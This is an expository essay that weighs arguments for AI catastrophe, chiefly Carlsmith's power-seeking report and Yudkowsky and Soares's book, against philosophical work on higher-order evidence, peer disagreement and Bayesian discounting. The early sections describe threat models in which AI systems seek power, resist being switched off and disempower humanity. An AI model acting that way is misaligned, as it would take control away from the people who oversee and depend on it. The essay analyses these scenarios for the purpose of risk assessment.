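# Persuasive arguments for AI catastrophe and the evidence that persuasive arguments often mislead

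## The argument for AI catastrophe and the reasons to distrust it

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for years that it is a real possibility, and books making the case for a general audience go back at least to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of the worry concerns alignment risk, the risk of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend. A separate argument is that people could use obedient AI systems to seize power.

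Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so the case for expecting one is largely a chain of reasoning. A reader can check whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. A reader can also ask how much weight to give an argument for seeming sound, given how many arguments that seemed sound have turned out to be wrong. Philosophers discuss this second question as a problem of "higher-order evidence", mostly using examples unrelated to AI.

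### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument is that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by three philosophers (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), calls this the Problem of Power-Seeking. A capable planner has a reason to want more resources and to want nobody to be able to switch it off, because both help it achieve almost any long-term aim, even one that doesn't mention power. If its aims conflict with human ones, people who try to correct it are obstacles to those aims.

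The most explicit version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, based on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. He sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

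1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%. Carlsmith does not defend this forecast in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. His main doubt is that collections of specialised systems, none of them a planner in the relevant sense, might do the same work.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%. Developers select for behaviour they can measure and do not directly control the objectives behind it. Against that, selecting hard against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and testing should expose many problems.
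4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. Carlsmith expects warnings before this point, and expects some developers to press on regardless.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40%. A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way short of losing the world.
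6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation: 95%.

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. The definition above already counts permanent disempowerment as an AI catastrophe, so the sixth premise could be dropped, which would raise the figure to 5.4%. A reader who takes the first premise as settled gets about 8% from the other five. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written in late 2025 as he moved to the AI company, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys humanity's future.

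Critics dispute whether multiplying guesses like this is a sound method, and Carlsmith lists several ways it can mislead. The argument's structure is fairly clear, but the resulting estimate is unstable. Carlsmith reports that the total ran from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end numbers for the premises, and that his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what considerations he had in mind.

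### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, reach a much stronger conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they hold that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they do not mean this as hyperbole. They define superintelligence as a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

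The argument starts with how companies make AI systems. A modern AI model begins as billions of random numbers, which an automatic process adjusts repeatedly until the outputs are good. Engineers do not write the model line by line. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) likens this to growing a plant with water and sunlight while knowing little about its DNA. The developers get a system that works, but they cannot tell from the numbers what it will do in new conditions.

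The next step in the argument is that training a system to behave in a certain way does not give it the aim behind that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. In the same way, they argue, a system trained to be helpful could end up with some odd preference that coincides with helpfulness during training but diverges from it once the system has more control over its surroundings. Very few of the preferences that could result would keep humans alive and well under all conditions. The system could harm people without malice, just as people destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land.

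The last claim is that humanity would lose a conflict with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how, and they think they do not need to. They argue that anyone can predict that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves. They call the details of the future "hard calls" and the outcome an "easy call".

The two cases have the same core argument and differ mainly over Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, that power-seeking systems would be hard to avoid building and that such systems would overpower humanity. Carlsmith gives each premise a 40% probability. Yudkowsky and Soares treat both as close to certain, at least for a superintelligence built by present methods. Their claim is also conditional on somebody building one, whereas Carlsmith's overall estimate includes the chance that nobody does by 2070.

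### First-order and higher-order evidence

If a reader goes through all this and can find nothing wrong with it, what they should believe depends on a question that philosophers usually approach through a story about a pilot. The version below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*.

Aisha is flying a small unpressurised plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges, dials and maps support either yes or no to a degree of 99%, but she has to calculate which. She concludes that she has enough, and the readings do support that answer. Then she checks her altitude and sees that she is at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get it right only half the time.

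She would be reckless to head out over the Pacific at 99% confidence. If she goes by the pilots' record alone, her confidence that she has enough fuel falls to 50%. But the gauges read the same as before, and her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank.

The readings are Aisha's first-order evidence, which is evidence that bears directly on the question. The news about hypoxia is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has reasoned, or can reason, about the question. If that news takes away her justification for believing she has enough fuel, philosophers call the loss higher-order defeat, though some deny that it ever happens.

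Ordinary counter-evidence would let Aisha go on trusting her arithmetic. If a warning light showed a fuel leak, for example, she could include the leak in her calculation. A closer comparison is a wall that looks red, until someone mentions that a red light is shining on it. Here too the belief loses its support without any sign that it is false. But as the philosopher Richard Feldman points out, the person looking at the wall can still say that a red appearance is generally a good reason to believe a wall is red, and that they responded to it properly until they heard about the light. Aisha can't say either of these things, because if she takes the warning seriously, she has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion.

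Joshua DiPaolo adds that the red light casts doubt only on the belief that the wall is red. Someone who thought the wall was *not* red would have no reason to reconsider. Hypoxia, however, would cast just as much doubt on Aisha's answer if she had concluded that she was short of fuel. David Christensen notes that her hypoxia casts doubt only on her own reasoning. A colleague on the ground with the same charts and readings could do the calculation and trust the answer.

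More strangely, Aisha seems obliged to leave good evidence unused. The readings in front of her still support the right answer. But most people would think it absurd for her to reason that the readings show she has enough fuel, that this is exactly what she concluded, and that the altitude has therefore not affected her. That reasoning relies on the calculation that is in doubt. To rule it out, many philosophers accept a principle called Independence, under which people judging their own reliability on a question must set aside the reasoning that is in doubt.

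These distinctions also apply to AI. A demonstration that some training method reliably produces the aims its designers chose would be ordinary first-order evidence against Carlsmith's third premise. News that a laboratory had misreported an experiment would be more like the red light, since it would discredit one piece of evidence without casting doubt on the reader's judgement. News that people are often wrong when they can find no flaw in an argument of this sort is like the hypoxia warning. It doesn't identify a bad premise, and it would apply equally to an argument that AI is safe if the reader had found no flaw in that one instead.

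The comparison is imperfect, though. Aisha knows that pilots at her altitude are right half the time. The reader of an argument about AI has no comparable figure, and much depends on what it would be. The reader also has no equivalent of a colleague on the ground. If people in general are poor judges of long arguments about unprecedented technology, then anyone the reader might consult has the same weakness.

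Dorst (2020), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, distinguishes two things the term "higher-order evidence" can mean, which are evidence that one's way of responding to evidence is unreliable and evidence that it is irrational. Someone who believes a textbook without knowing it is full of fabrications is rational but gets things wrong. A reader of arguments about AI could likewise reason well from a one-sided selection of material. Readers who are confident that they reasoned carefully have therefore addressed the doubt about their rationality, but they still need to consider whether their conclusions are reliable.

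### Three reasons for doubt

Higher-order evidence about AI catastrophe comes in three kinds, and they are worth keeping apart because different facts would strengthen or weaken each.

Convincing arguments are often false. Dorst offers an explanation that fits publicly circulated arguments particularly well. People repeat good arguments because they are good, and bad ones because they *seem* good, so a bad argument that has spread far enough to reach a stranger has already seemed plausible to others. In Dorst's example, which uses invented numbers, a completely rational person would be 80% confident that a good argument is good but only 60% confident that a bad one is bad, and so would still give the bad argument a 40% chance of being good. Failing to find a flaw is therefore some evidence that an argument is good, but weaker evidence than it feels like. Carlsmith has a similar misgiving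 about his own report. He thinks it describes "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

Informed people disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%. Carlsmith has spent years on the same problem and has never published a figure near that. Kraus finds the thesis of Yudkowsky's book unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence. In The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who has argued directly with Yudkowsky for years accepts about half of what the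 book says. The reviewer grants that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals could kill everyone, but thinks the book barely defends its assumption that nobody can soon build one that answers questions honestly and has no other long-term goals.

Objections like these provide two kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse. Kraus's point about alignment is first-order evidence for a reader who follows and weighs it. The fact that Kraus studied the argument and was not convinced is higher-order evidence, and it would count for something even if the reader had never heard his reasons. But this disagreement supports complacency less than it may seem to. Kraus thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, and the reviewer in The Argument thinks no one should be building superintelligence. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely the disaster is and how much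 anyone can know about it now. Surveys and forecasting tournaments can show how widely opinion varies beyond these few writers.

Beliefs about AI catastrophe have suspicious causes. The standard example outside AI is religion. Someone who realises they would hold another faith if they had grown up in another community may start to question their own. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* gives a similar account of AI, tracing the present talk of superintelligence to overlapping subcultures that grew out of tech circles in the early 2000s. One branch reasoned that even an exceedingly rare event deserves large spending now if its consequences would be catastrophic enough. In some AI safety circles, he writes, people now take the coming of superintelligence as "an article of faith".

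Carlsmith concedes part of this. The people he talks to most about AI risk are his friends and colleagues, and most of them are in his life partly because they share the concern. He expects that to colour his thinking in ways he cannot fully correct. His move to Anthropic also made him worry that a salary, company shares and the opinions of new colleagues might make him less inclined to stress the danger. Beliefs on either side can have suspect causes, and a history like Newport's does not by itself show that a belief is false. It does affect how much weight outsiders should give to the belief's popularity in a given circle.

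### A reader between 2% and 50%

A reader who gave AI catastrophe a 2% chance before encountering the argument could reach about 50% by taking it at face value. If the reader treats Carlsmith's first premise as settled, is persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares that the third and fifth are certain, and keeps Carlsmith's figures for the rest, the probabilities multiply to 49%.

That is a large move, from odds of 1 to 49 up to even odds. Justifying it would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49, meaning evidence 49 times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Evidence that strong would be remarkable, and the reader has observed only an argument with no visible flaw.

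Going back to 2% is not obviously safe either. The reader also reached that figure by judgement, perhaps hastily, and whatever makes people unreliable about AI may have affected it too. In Aisha's story, the pilots' record makes 50% a natural estimate to settle on. The reader has no such record and must settle on an estimate some other way. There are five broad positions on how to do this.

- Those who discount convincing arguments would have the reader treat the argument as weak evidence and stay fairly close to 2%, since false conclusions attract convincing arguments too.
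- On a conciliatory view, the reader should move away from 50% by an amount that depends on how reliable they, and the people who disagree with them, are likely to be on such a question.
- On a steadfast view, if the argument really does support 50%, the reader may believe 50% and go on trusting that judgement in spite of the doubts.
- Level-splitting has the reader believe 50%, if that is what the argument supports, while doubting that 50% is the rational figure.
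- A debunking argument would have the reader look at what caused the belief, and give up any figure whose causes have no suitable connection to the truth.

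## Treating a convincing argument as weak evidence

In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading pseudohistory when he was young. He considers Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which redates much of the ancient world, one of the best examples. The book seemed so obviously right that he could barely be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he read them, he couldn't believe he had ever fallen for it. Then he read the rebuttals to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted the book. The same thing happened for several more rounds.

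Reading other cranks got Alexander out of this. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them had what looked like overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Some of these theories had to be false, yet they had all seemed practically proven. Alexander decided that he was gullible about ancient history and that, unless he wanted to spend thirty years studying the Near East, he should believe the archaeology professors. If someone now shows him a good argument that historians are completely wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

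Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to describe when someone stops trying after repeated failure. Alexander calls his own policy epistemic learned helplessness because he expects to misjudge such arguments, so he doesn't try to judge them. He thinks most people should do the same about most things. He thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and that there are specialists who could do the same to him. Anyone who felt bound to accept every argument they couldn't answer could be manipulated by politicians, crooked businessmen and smooth-talking lovers.

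Clever people also treat convincing arguments as weak evidence. Alexander has never heard a coherent rebuttal of the simulation argument, which concludes that people may be living inside a computer simulation, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. He mentions a critic who complained that doctors ignore exciting new studies and then, almost immediately, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. Alexander thinks doctors ignore new studies because so many studies are wrong.

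The philosopher Michael Huemer defended a related position in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (2005). He compares three ways of approaching a controversial issue: accepting what the experts conclude, weighing the arguments oneself, and giving up on finding the answer. Courses in critical thinking recommend weighing the arguments, but Huemer argues that either of the other two is usually better. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* goes further, arguing that people should typically defer to experts without using any of their own reasons about the subject.

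A newcomer to the case for AI catastrophe is in much the same position as the young Alexander, because they may have spent only a weekend with an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares have had two decades to refine.

### How far a convincing argument should move the reader

Alexander gives the underlying logic in a single parenthesis. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion, and he should keep the belief he started with. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, covers the more likely situation in which true arguments have some advantage. Stated in odds, it is:

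odds after = odds before × P(convinced, if true) / P(convinced, if false)

The likelihood ratio is P(convinced, if true) divided by P(convinced, if false). These are the probabilities that the reader would find the argument convincing if its conclusion were true and if it were false.

Suppose the reader who starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, finds arguments of this kind convincing 90% of the time when the conclusion is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Being convinced then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so they become 1.5 to 49, or about 3%. If the reader is convinced only 10% of the time when the conclusion is false, the odds are multiplied by 9 and the probability rises to about 15.5%.

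Counting cases may make it easier to see why the first figure is so low. Suppose there are 1,000 startling claims, each with a skilled advocate, and 20 of them are true. The reader accepts 18 of the true claims and 60% of the 980 false ones, which is 588. Only 18 of the reader's 606 new beliefs are correct.

| How often false conclusions convince the reader | Likelihood ratio | 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|
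| 90% | 1 | 2% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3% |
| 30% | 3 | 6% |
| 10% | 9 | 15.5% |
| 1.8% | 49 | 50% |

The table assumes that true conclusions convince the reader 90% of the time. Raising that to 100% would make little difference. The result depends almost entirely on how often false conclusions convince the reader, and reaching 50% requires that this happen less than one time in fifty. The percentages are only illustrations, since how often false arguments convince people is an empirical question.

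Alexander found several incompatible crank theories convincing, which gave him a rough measure of how often he accepts false ones. At most one of the theories could be true, so the rate must be high. A reader can try something similar with AI by reading a strong case on each side. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the standard argument step by step and lists the gaps Grace sees in it. If a reader found no flaw in the standard argument and then finds Grace's list equally compelling, they have learned that their being convinced is weak evidence. They have some reason to think better of their judgement if they had already written down most of her objections before reading the list.

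Further arguments can add up, but only if they are independent. It would take ten independent arguments with a ratio of 1.5, or two with a ratio of 9, to raise the reader's probability from 2% to above 50%. The chapters of one book aren't independent, and neither are ten essays by people who learned the argument from each other, because they could all share the same mistake.

Alexander also describes his policy in stronger terms than the formula supports. He says he will refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the person arguing with him is right. But ignoring an argument leaves a belief unchanged, and this reader started with a one in fifty chance of catastrophe, which is well above the slightest possibility. An argument's failure to prove its conclusion also isn't evidence against the conclusion, unless we would expect to have a proof by now if the conclusion were true.

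### Ways to recognise a suspect argument

Nobody can discount every convincing argument, so people have proposed tests for which ones to discount. In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests asking how hard it would be to abuse a style of reasoning to argue for whatever one already wanted to believe. A style that is easy to abuse has low galaxy brain resistance. He compares this property to falsifiability in science, and writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing". A style with low resistance produces convincing arguments for false conclusions about as easily as for true ones, so its likelihood ratio in the formula is close to 1.

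Some parts of the case for AI catastrophe do better on this test than others. Yudkowsky and Soares call humanity's defeat an easy call, even though the details are hard to predict. An optimist could use the same wording to argue that society will adapt to AI, even though nobody can predict how. We can safely predict that Stockfish will beat a human because chess programs have a long record of beating people, but superintelligence has no record. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a superintelligence, as they define it, would be better at strategy too. That is a reason to expect it to win, and the optimist would also need a reason. Carlsmith's argument is harder to misuse because it gives each of its six premises a probability, so a critic can say which number is wrong. But his total ranged from 1% to 40% depending on the inputs, which leaves someone who wants a particular answer plenty of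 room to choose inputs that produce it.

Buterin also recommends defences that work even when people can't find the flaw in an argument. He suggests holding some firm moral rules that override clever reasoning, and avoiding incentives that would distort one's thinking. For example, he advises would-be AI safety researchers not to work for a company that speeds up progress on frontier, fully autonomous AI.

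In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, objects more specifically to arguments on AI, saying he distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts. His example is Georgism, the proposal to fund government entirely from a tax on land value. The supply of land is fixed and its site value doesn't depend on anything the owner does, so the tax should distort nobody's decisions. This reasoning appears sound and has persuaded many people, but it has two flaws that are hidden while "land value" remains an abstraction. The first is that somebody has to measure the value of the land, which can introduce inefficiency. The economist David Friedman found the second. As Sempere understands it, the tax rewards people for the difference their own improvement makes, taken by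 itself, while an efficient system would reward their Shapley value, a share of the credit that takes account of what everyone else contributed and is much harder to estimate.

Sempere thinks arguments about AI have the same weakness. Many of those he absorbed seemed to be about something like AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfectly rational agent, or a much more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that searched for its own problem-solving rules. Thinking about such systems is a good way to come up with things that could go wrong, but it doesn't show that they will go wrong in systems built by deep learning, the method behind current AI. Sempere was unsure whether some of the old fears carried over, including alien values, a desire for world domination and skilled long-term deception. He writes that such concepts "shift like sand under your feet" when people use them to predict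 events decades away.

Small doubts of this kind compound over a long argument. If each of six steps had an independent 90% chance of using concepts that fit the real systems, the chance that all six did would be only 53%. The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, and people who expect catastrophe often say that it could happen in many ways. Soares has argued that breaking the risk into a chain of steps, as Carlsmith does, biases the estimate downwards. Sempere felt social pressure to accept this outright, but preferred to give some probability to each view because he thinks several separate things probably do have to go wrong.

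Sempere also objects to using arguments about unlimited intelligence to predict particular dangers in the near future. He accepts that an arbitrarily capable process would be very dangerous, and that AI will be very dangerous at some point because it keeps improving. But he argues that a danger that is overwhelming at the limit may first appear in a milder form that people can deal with. This is a good objection to estimates like an 80% chance of doom by 2070, the sort he was writing against. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim is about what happens if anyone builds a superintelligence, whenever that may be.

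Sempere's own estimate of doom was about 10%. He gave only about a 40% chance that building advanced power-seeking systems would be possible and affordable by 2070, so his estimate of doom *given* such systems was about 25%. The 40% now looks low. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives a 75% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2045. Sempere's doubt that the technology would arrive explains much of the gap between his 10% and the estimates he was criticising, and that doubt weakens as the technology arrives.

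### True ideas that sound strange

Alexander accepts the objection that a person who ignores convincing arguments for strange conclusions will also ignore the true ones. He notes that in some communities "astrology doesn't work" is the strange conclusion. He writes that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong, and publicise it until ordinary people start to consider it. He is glad that the world has both these people and those who distrust arguments.

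That division of labour needs time. Doctors can ignore a promising study because somebody will run a larger one, and if the treatment works they will hear about it. An AI catastrophe is permanent by definition, so a public that waits for experience may find out too late. A smaller disaster might come first and persuade people who ignore arguments. Alexander estimates a 50% chance that, before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI, such a "warning shot" will frighten people as much as the 11 September attacks did.

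A defender of the discount can reply that Bayes's rule doesn't block new ideas. If true and false arguments convince the reader equally often, ignoring them loses nothing, because they gave the reader no usable information. The harm comes from setting the ratio too low, which is easy to do by accident. The reader presumably started at 2% partly because AI catastrophe seems strange. If the reader then dismisses the argument because its conclusion is strange, the strangeness is counted twice. A legitimate reason for a low ratio is that arguments about unprecedented events are hard to check, so more false ones convince the reader.

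### Readers who know the field

Alexander trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but makes an exception for "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". Most readers know little about AI, but it is less clear that arguments for AI catastrophe are infamously deceptive. Pseudohistory is infamous because settled scholarship refutes it, and Alexander could rely on the professors when he stopped trusting himself. He says he can't do that with AI alignment, because most of the specialists who know the details are on one side, while ordinary people, ordinary AI experts and common sense are on the other, and he gives the two sides about equal weight. He still estimates a 20% chance, given current safety efforts, that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity.

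Someone with real skill in the field ought to have a better ratio. In the table, a reader who lets through 10% of false conclusions should end up at 15.5%, about five times as high as one who lets through 60%. But the skill has to be in judging this kind of argument. A machine-learning engineer is constantly corrected about whether a model trains properly, but gets no such feedback on whether arguments about superintelligence are sound. General intelligence may not help much either. Alexander speculates that engineers are surprisingly common among terrorists partly because they are clever enough never to have lost an argument badly, and so have never learned to be wary of convincing ones.

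Expertise can also give people evidence other than arguments. Sempere worries that he may have made himself unable to learn from what others say about AI risk, and he admits this might be an unnecessary handicap. He lists some ways he could still change his mind, such as making predictions to see which ways of thinking do best, experimenting with the latest models himself, or deferring to people he has independent reason to trust. Readers who heavily discount arguments have more reason to look for such evidence.

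### Persuasive arguments that AI will be safe

The case for discounting a convincing argument doesn't depend on what the argument is about, just as Aisha's hypoxia would cast doubt on either answer about her fuel. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, calls this feature object-independence and gives a political example. Ron is a Republican and Don is a Democrat. Each thinks his own party will probably win the next election, and each learns that he tends to be too pessimistic about political outcomes he wants. The same discovery should make Ron more confident of a Republican victory and Don more confident of a Democratic one.

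Learning that convincing arguments often mislead should likewise bring a reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe back down if they have just finished *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and back up if they have just found a persuasive argument for safety. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer critics who say that their company's work will destroy the world, and complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to respond to. Their company gives them an obvious stake in the answer. Suppose a reader whose estimate is 2% finds such a reply so convincing that taking it at face value would lower their estimate to 0.1%. If they treat it as weak evidence instead, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of safety, their estimate should fall only to about 1.3%.

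The discount therefore keeps people near their starting estimates. A reader who started at 50% and applied the same ratio of 1.5 would go up to 60% after a convincing argument for catastrophe, or down to 40% after one for safety. That reader and the one who started at 2% could both follow the policy perfectly and still disagree greatly, and neither could use the policy to find out whether their starting estimate was wrong.

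The discount need not be the same size on both sides. DiPaolo separates whether to revise a belief from what to believe afterwards, and only the first question can be answered without considering the content. If one side has more people working full time on its arguments, more of its false conclusions will have convincing arguments behind them. Sempere thinks this is true of those who warn about AI, though companies that sell AI have plenty of money to spend on reassurance.

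Alexander is more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety, partly because several techniques for achieving it look promising to him. He adds that they probably look promising because he doesn't understand them well enough to see what is wrong with them.

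## Conciliatory views: adjusting to one's reliability and to disagreement

Conciliatory views hold that people should adjust their beliefs based on the record of people who reason as they do and the opinions of others who have studied the same question. According to these views, this higher-order evidence should change a person's belief about the question itself, even if they reasoned correctly the first time. It also gives readers a way to find out whether their starting estimates were wrong, which discounting convincing arguments does not.

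Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) uses a restaurant bill as its main example. Two friends agree to add a 20% tip, split the bill and round up to the nearest dollar, and each does the sum in their head. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed and checked with a calculator, each turned out to be right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Even opponents of conciliatory views usually accept that the friend who got $43 should now be much less sure of it, and not significantly more confident in $43 than in $45, whether or not $43 is correct.

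### Why the disputed reasoning has to be set aside

Christensen thinks conciliatory and steadfast philosophers disagree about whether people may use their own reasoning on a question when judging how far to trust someone who reached a different answer. If they may, the friend who calculated $43 can argue that the share is $43, that anyone who got $45 made a mistake, and that the other friend's answer is therefore no reason for doubt. The friend who calculated $45 can argue the same in reverse. An amateur could dismiss every expert in a field this way, one at a time, without learning anything about them.

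Independence rules out this move for both sides of the AI debate. A reader convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares cannot reason that their argument is sound, that Kraus rejects it, and that Kraus must therefore have misunderstood it. Nor can a reader who finds the idea absurd treat Yudkowsky's near-certainty as proof of his bad judgement.

Independence still allows facts *about* the reasoning. Christensen changes the story so that the first friend works the sum out on paper, checks it, and repeats it several ways on a good calculator, getting $43 every time. The other friend appears to do the same and gets $45. Many people feel that the first friend should hardly lower her confidence. Christensen largely agrees, and thinks Independence permits this. Two people who check a simple sum that carefully almost never end up with different answers, so something odd has happened. One of them may be drunk,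 having a psychotic episode, or joking. The first friend can rule out most of these explanations for herself but not for her companion. She could have written down this argument before the bill arrived, because it doesn't use the figure $43.

Few readers of an argument about AI could claim the same exemption, because they can't check the argument with a calculator, and careful people often reach different conclusions about superintelligence.

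### Calibration and base rates

Aisha's altimeter, rather than another person's disagreement, warned her that she might be wrong. Conciliatory philosophers treat the two kinds of warning alike. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White asks whether people should regard their own beliefs, as well as other people's, as readings from a more or less reliable instrument. Under the Calibration Rule he discusses, they should. Roughly, if someone concludes that a claim is true, their confidence in it should equal the reliability they would have expected of themselves on such a question before they began thinking about it. White sees difficulties with this rule, and uses probability theory to argue that people who think of themselves as thermometers may be less badly off than they seem.

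Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, objects that the idea relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is to begin with. In Aisha's case, if 95% of the pilots who set out for Hawaii have enough fuel, and her calculation is no better than a coin toss, she should be 95% confident that she has enough. She should be 50% confident only if she had no idea either way before she did the calculation.

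For rare events the mistake is the opposite one. A reader who accepts 90% of true startling claims and 10% of false ones judges 90% of all such claims correctly. But if only 2% of the claims are true, a claim this reader accepts still has only a 15.5% chance of being true, the same as under the discount. If they find an argument for AI catastrophe convincing and set their confidence at 90% to match their reliability, they will be far too confident.

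The rule is safe if "reliability" means the share of similar conclusions that turned out to be true. It then gives the same answers as Bayes's rule did for the discount, so the reader can't use it to judge whether 2% was a sensible place to start, though other people's opinions might help with that.

### The Equal Weight View

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) gave the best-known rule for responding to disagreement. Philosophers call someone an epistemic peer if they are as well informed and as likely to be right on a question as oneself. Elga uses a simpler test, on which Ann counts Beth as a peer if she thinks that, if they disagree, each is equally likely to be the one who is mistaken. His Equal Weight View says that when Ann finds that Beth disagrees with her, her confidence that she is right should equal the chance she would have given beforehand to being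 right if they disagreed, which is 50% if she counts Beth as a peer.

"Beforehand" means setting aside one's reasoning about the disputed question, even if one settled it years before meeting the adviser. In the same way, a person might ask what they would think of Jennifer Lopez if they ignored everything they had read in the tabloids. People may still consider the circumstances, so if the day turns very hot and Ann knows that Beth thinks poorly in the heat, Ann should favour her own answer. She should also favour it if she works out her share of a modest dinner as $28 and Beth says $280, because she would have expected to be right in any disagreement where Beth's answer struck her as insane. But if she learns that Beth finds $28 just as insane, and that the two of them have been in this position before and been wrong about equally often, she no longer has that reason to favour her own answer.

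Elga argues for the view by asking what would follow if it were false. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If each could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree, then after enough disagreements each could reasonably be almost certain of having the better record, and so of being the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, even if one of them really is better, because they have only compared their answers.

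### One peer at 2%

Suppose the argument has persuaded the reader that the chance of catastrophe is 50%, while a friend the reader considers a peer puts it at 2%. It matters whether the friend has read the argument. Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5% without knowing that someone has been seeding the clouds. The person who seeded them should ask what the forecaster would think if she knew, rather than adopt her 5%. A friend who is at 2% because they have never considered the argument is in the same position the reader was in before reading it. The more interesting case is a friend who has read the same book just as carefully and stayed at 2%.

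The obvious way to give both opinions equal weight is to average the probabilities, which gives 26%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. The reader's odds are 1 to 1 and the friend's are 1 to 49, so the geometric mean is 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%. Both methods treat the two people the same, but the first answer is more than twice the second.

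| Peers at 2%, with the reader at 50% | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| 9 | 6.8% | 2.9% |
| 99 | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The methods differ because they measure distance differently. In percentage points, 26% is halfway between 2% and 50%. Measured by the strength of evidence needed, 26% is much closer to 50%, because moving from 2% to 26% takes a likelihood ratio of about 17 and moving from 26% to 50% takes less than 3. The halfway point by this measure is 12.5%, since moving there from 2% and moving from there to 50% each take a likelihood ratio of 7.

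How small the lower number is also has almost no effect on a simple average. If the friend were at 0.02%, the average would be 25%, about the same as before, while the geometric mean would fall to 1.4%. But a single peer who put the chance at exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, however many people disagreed.

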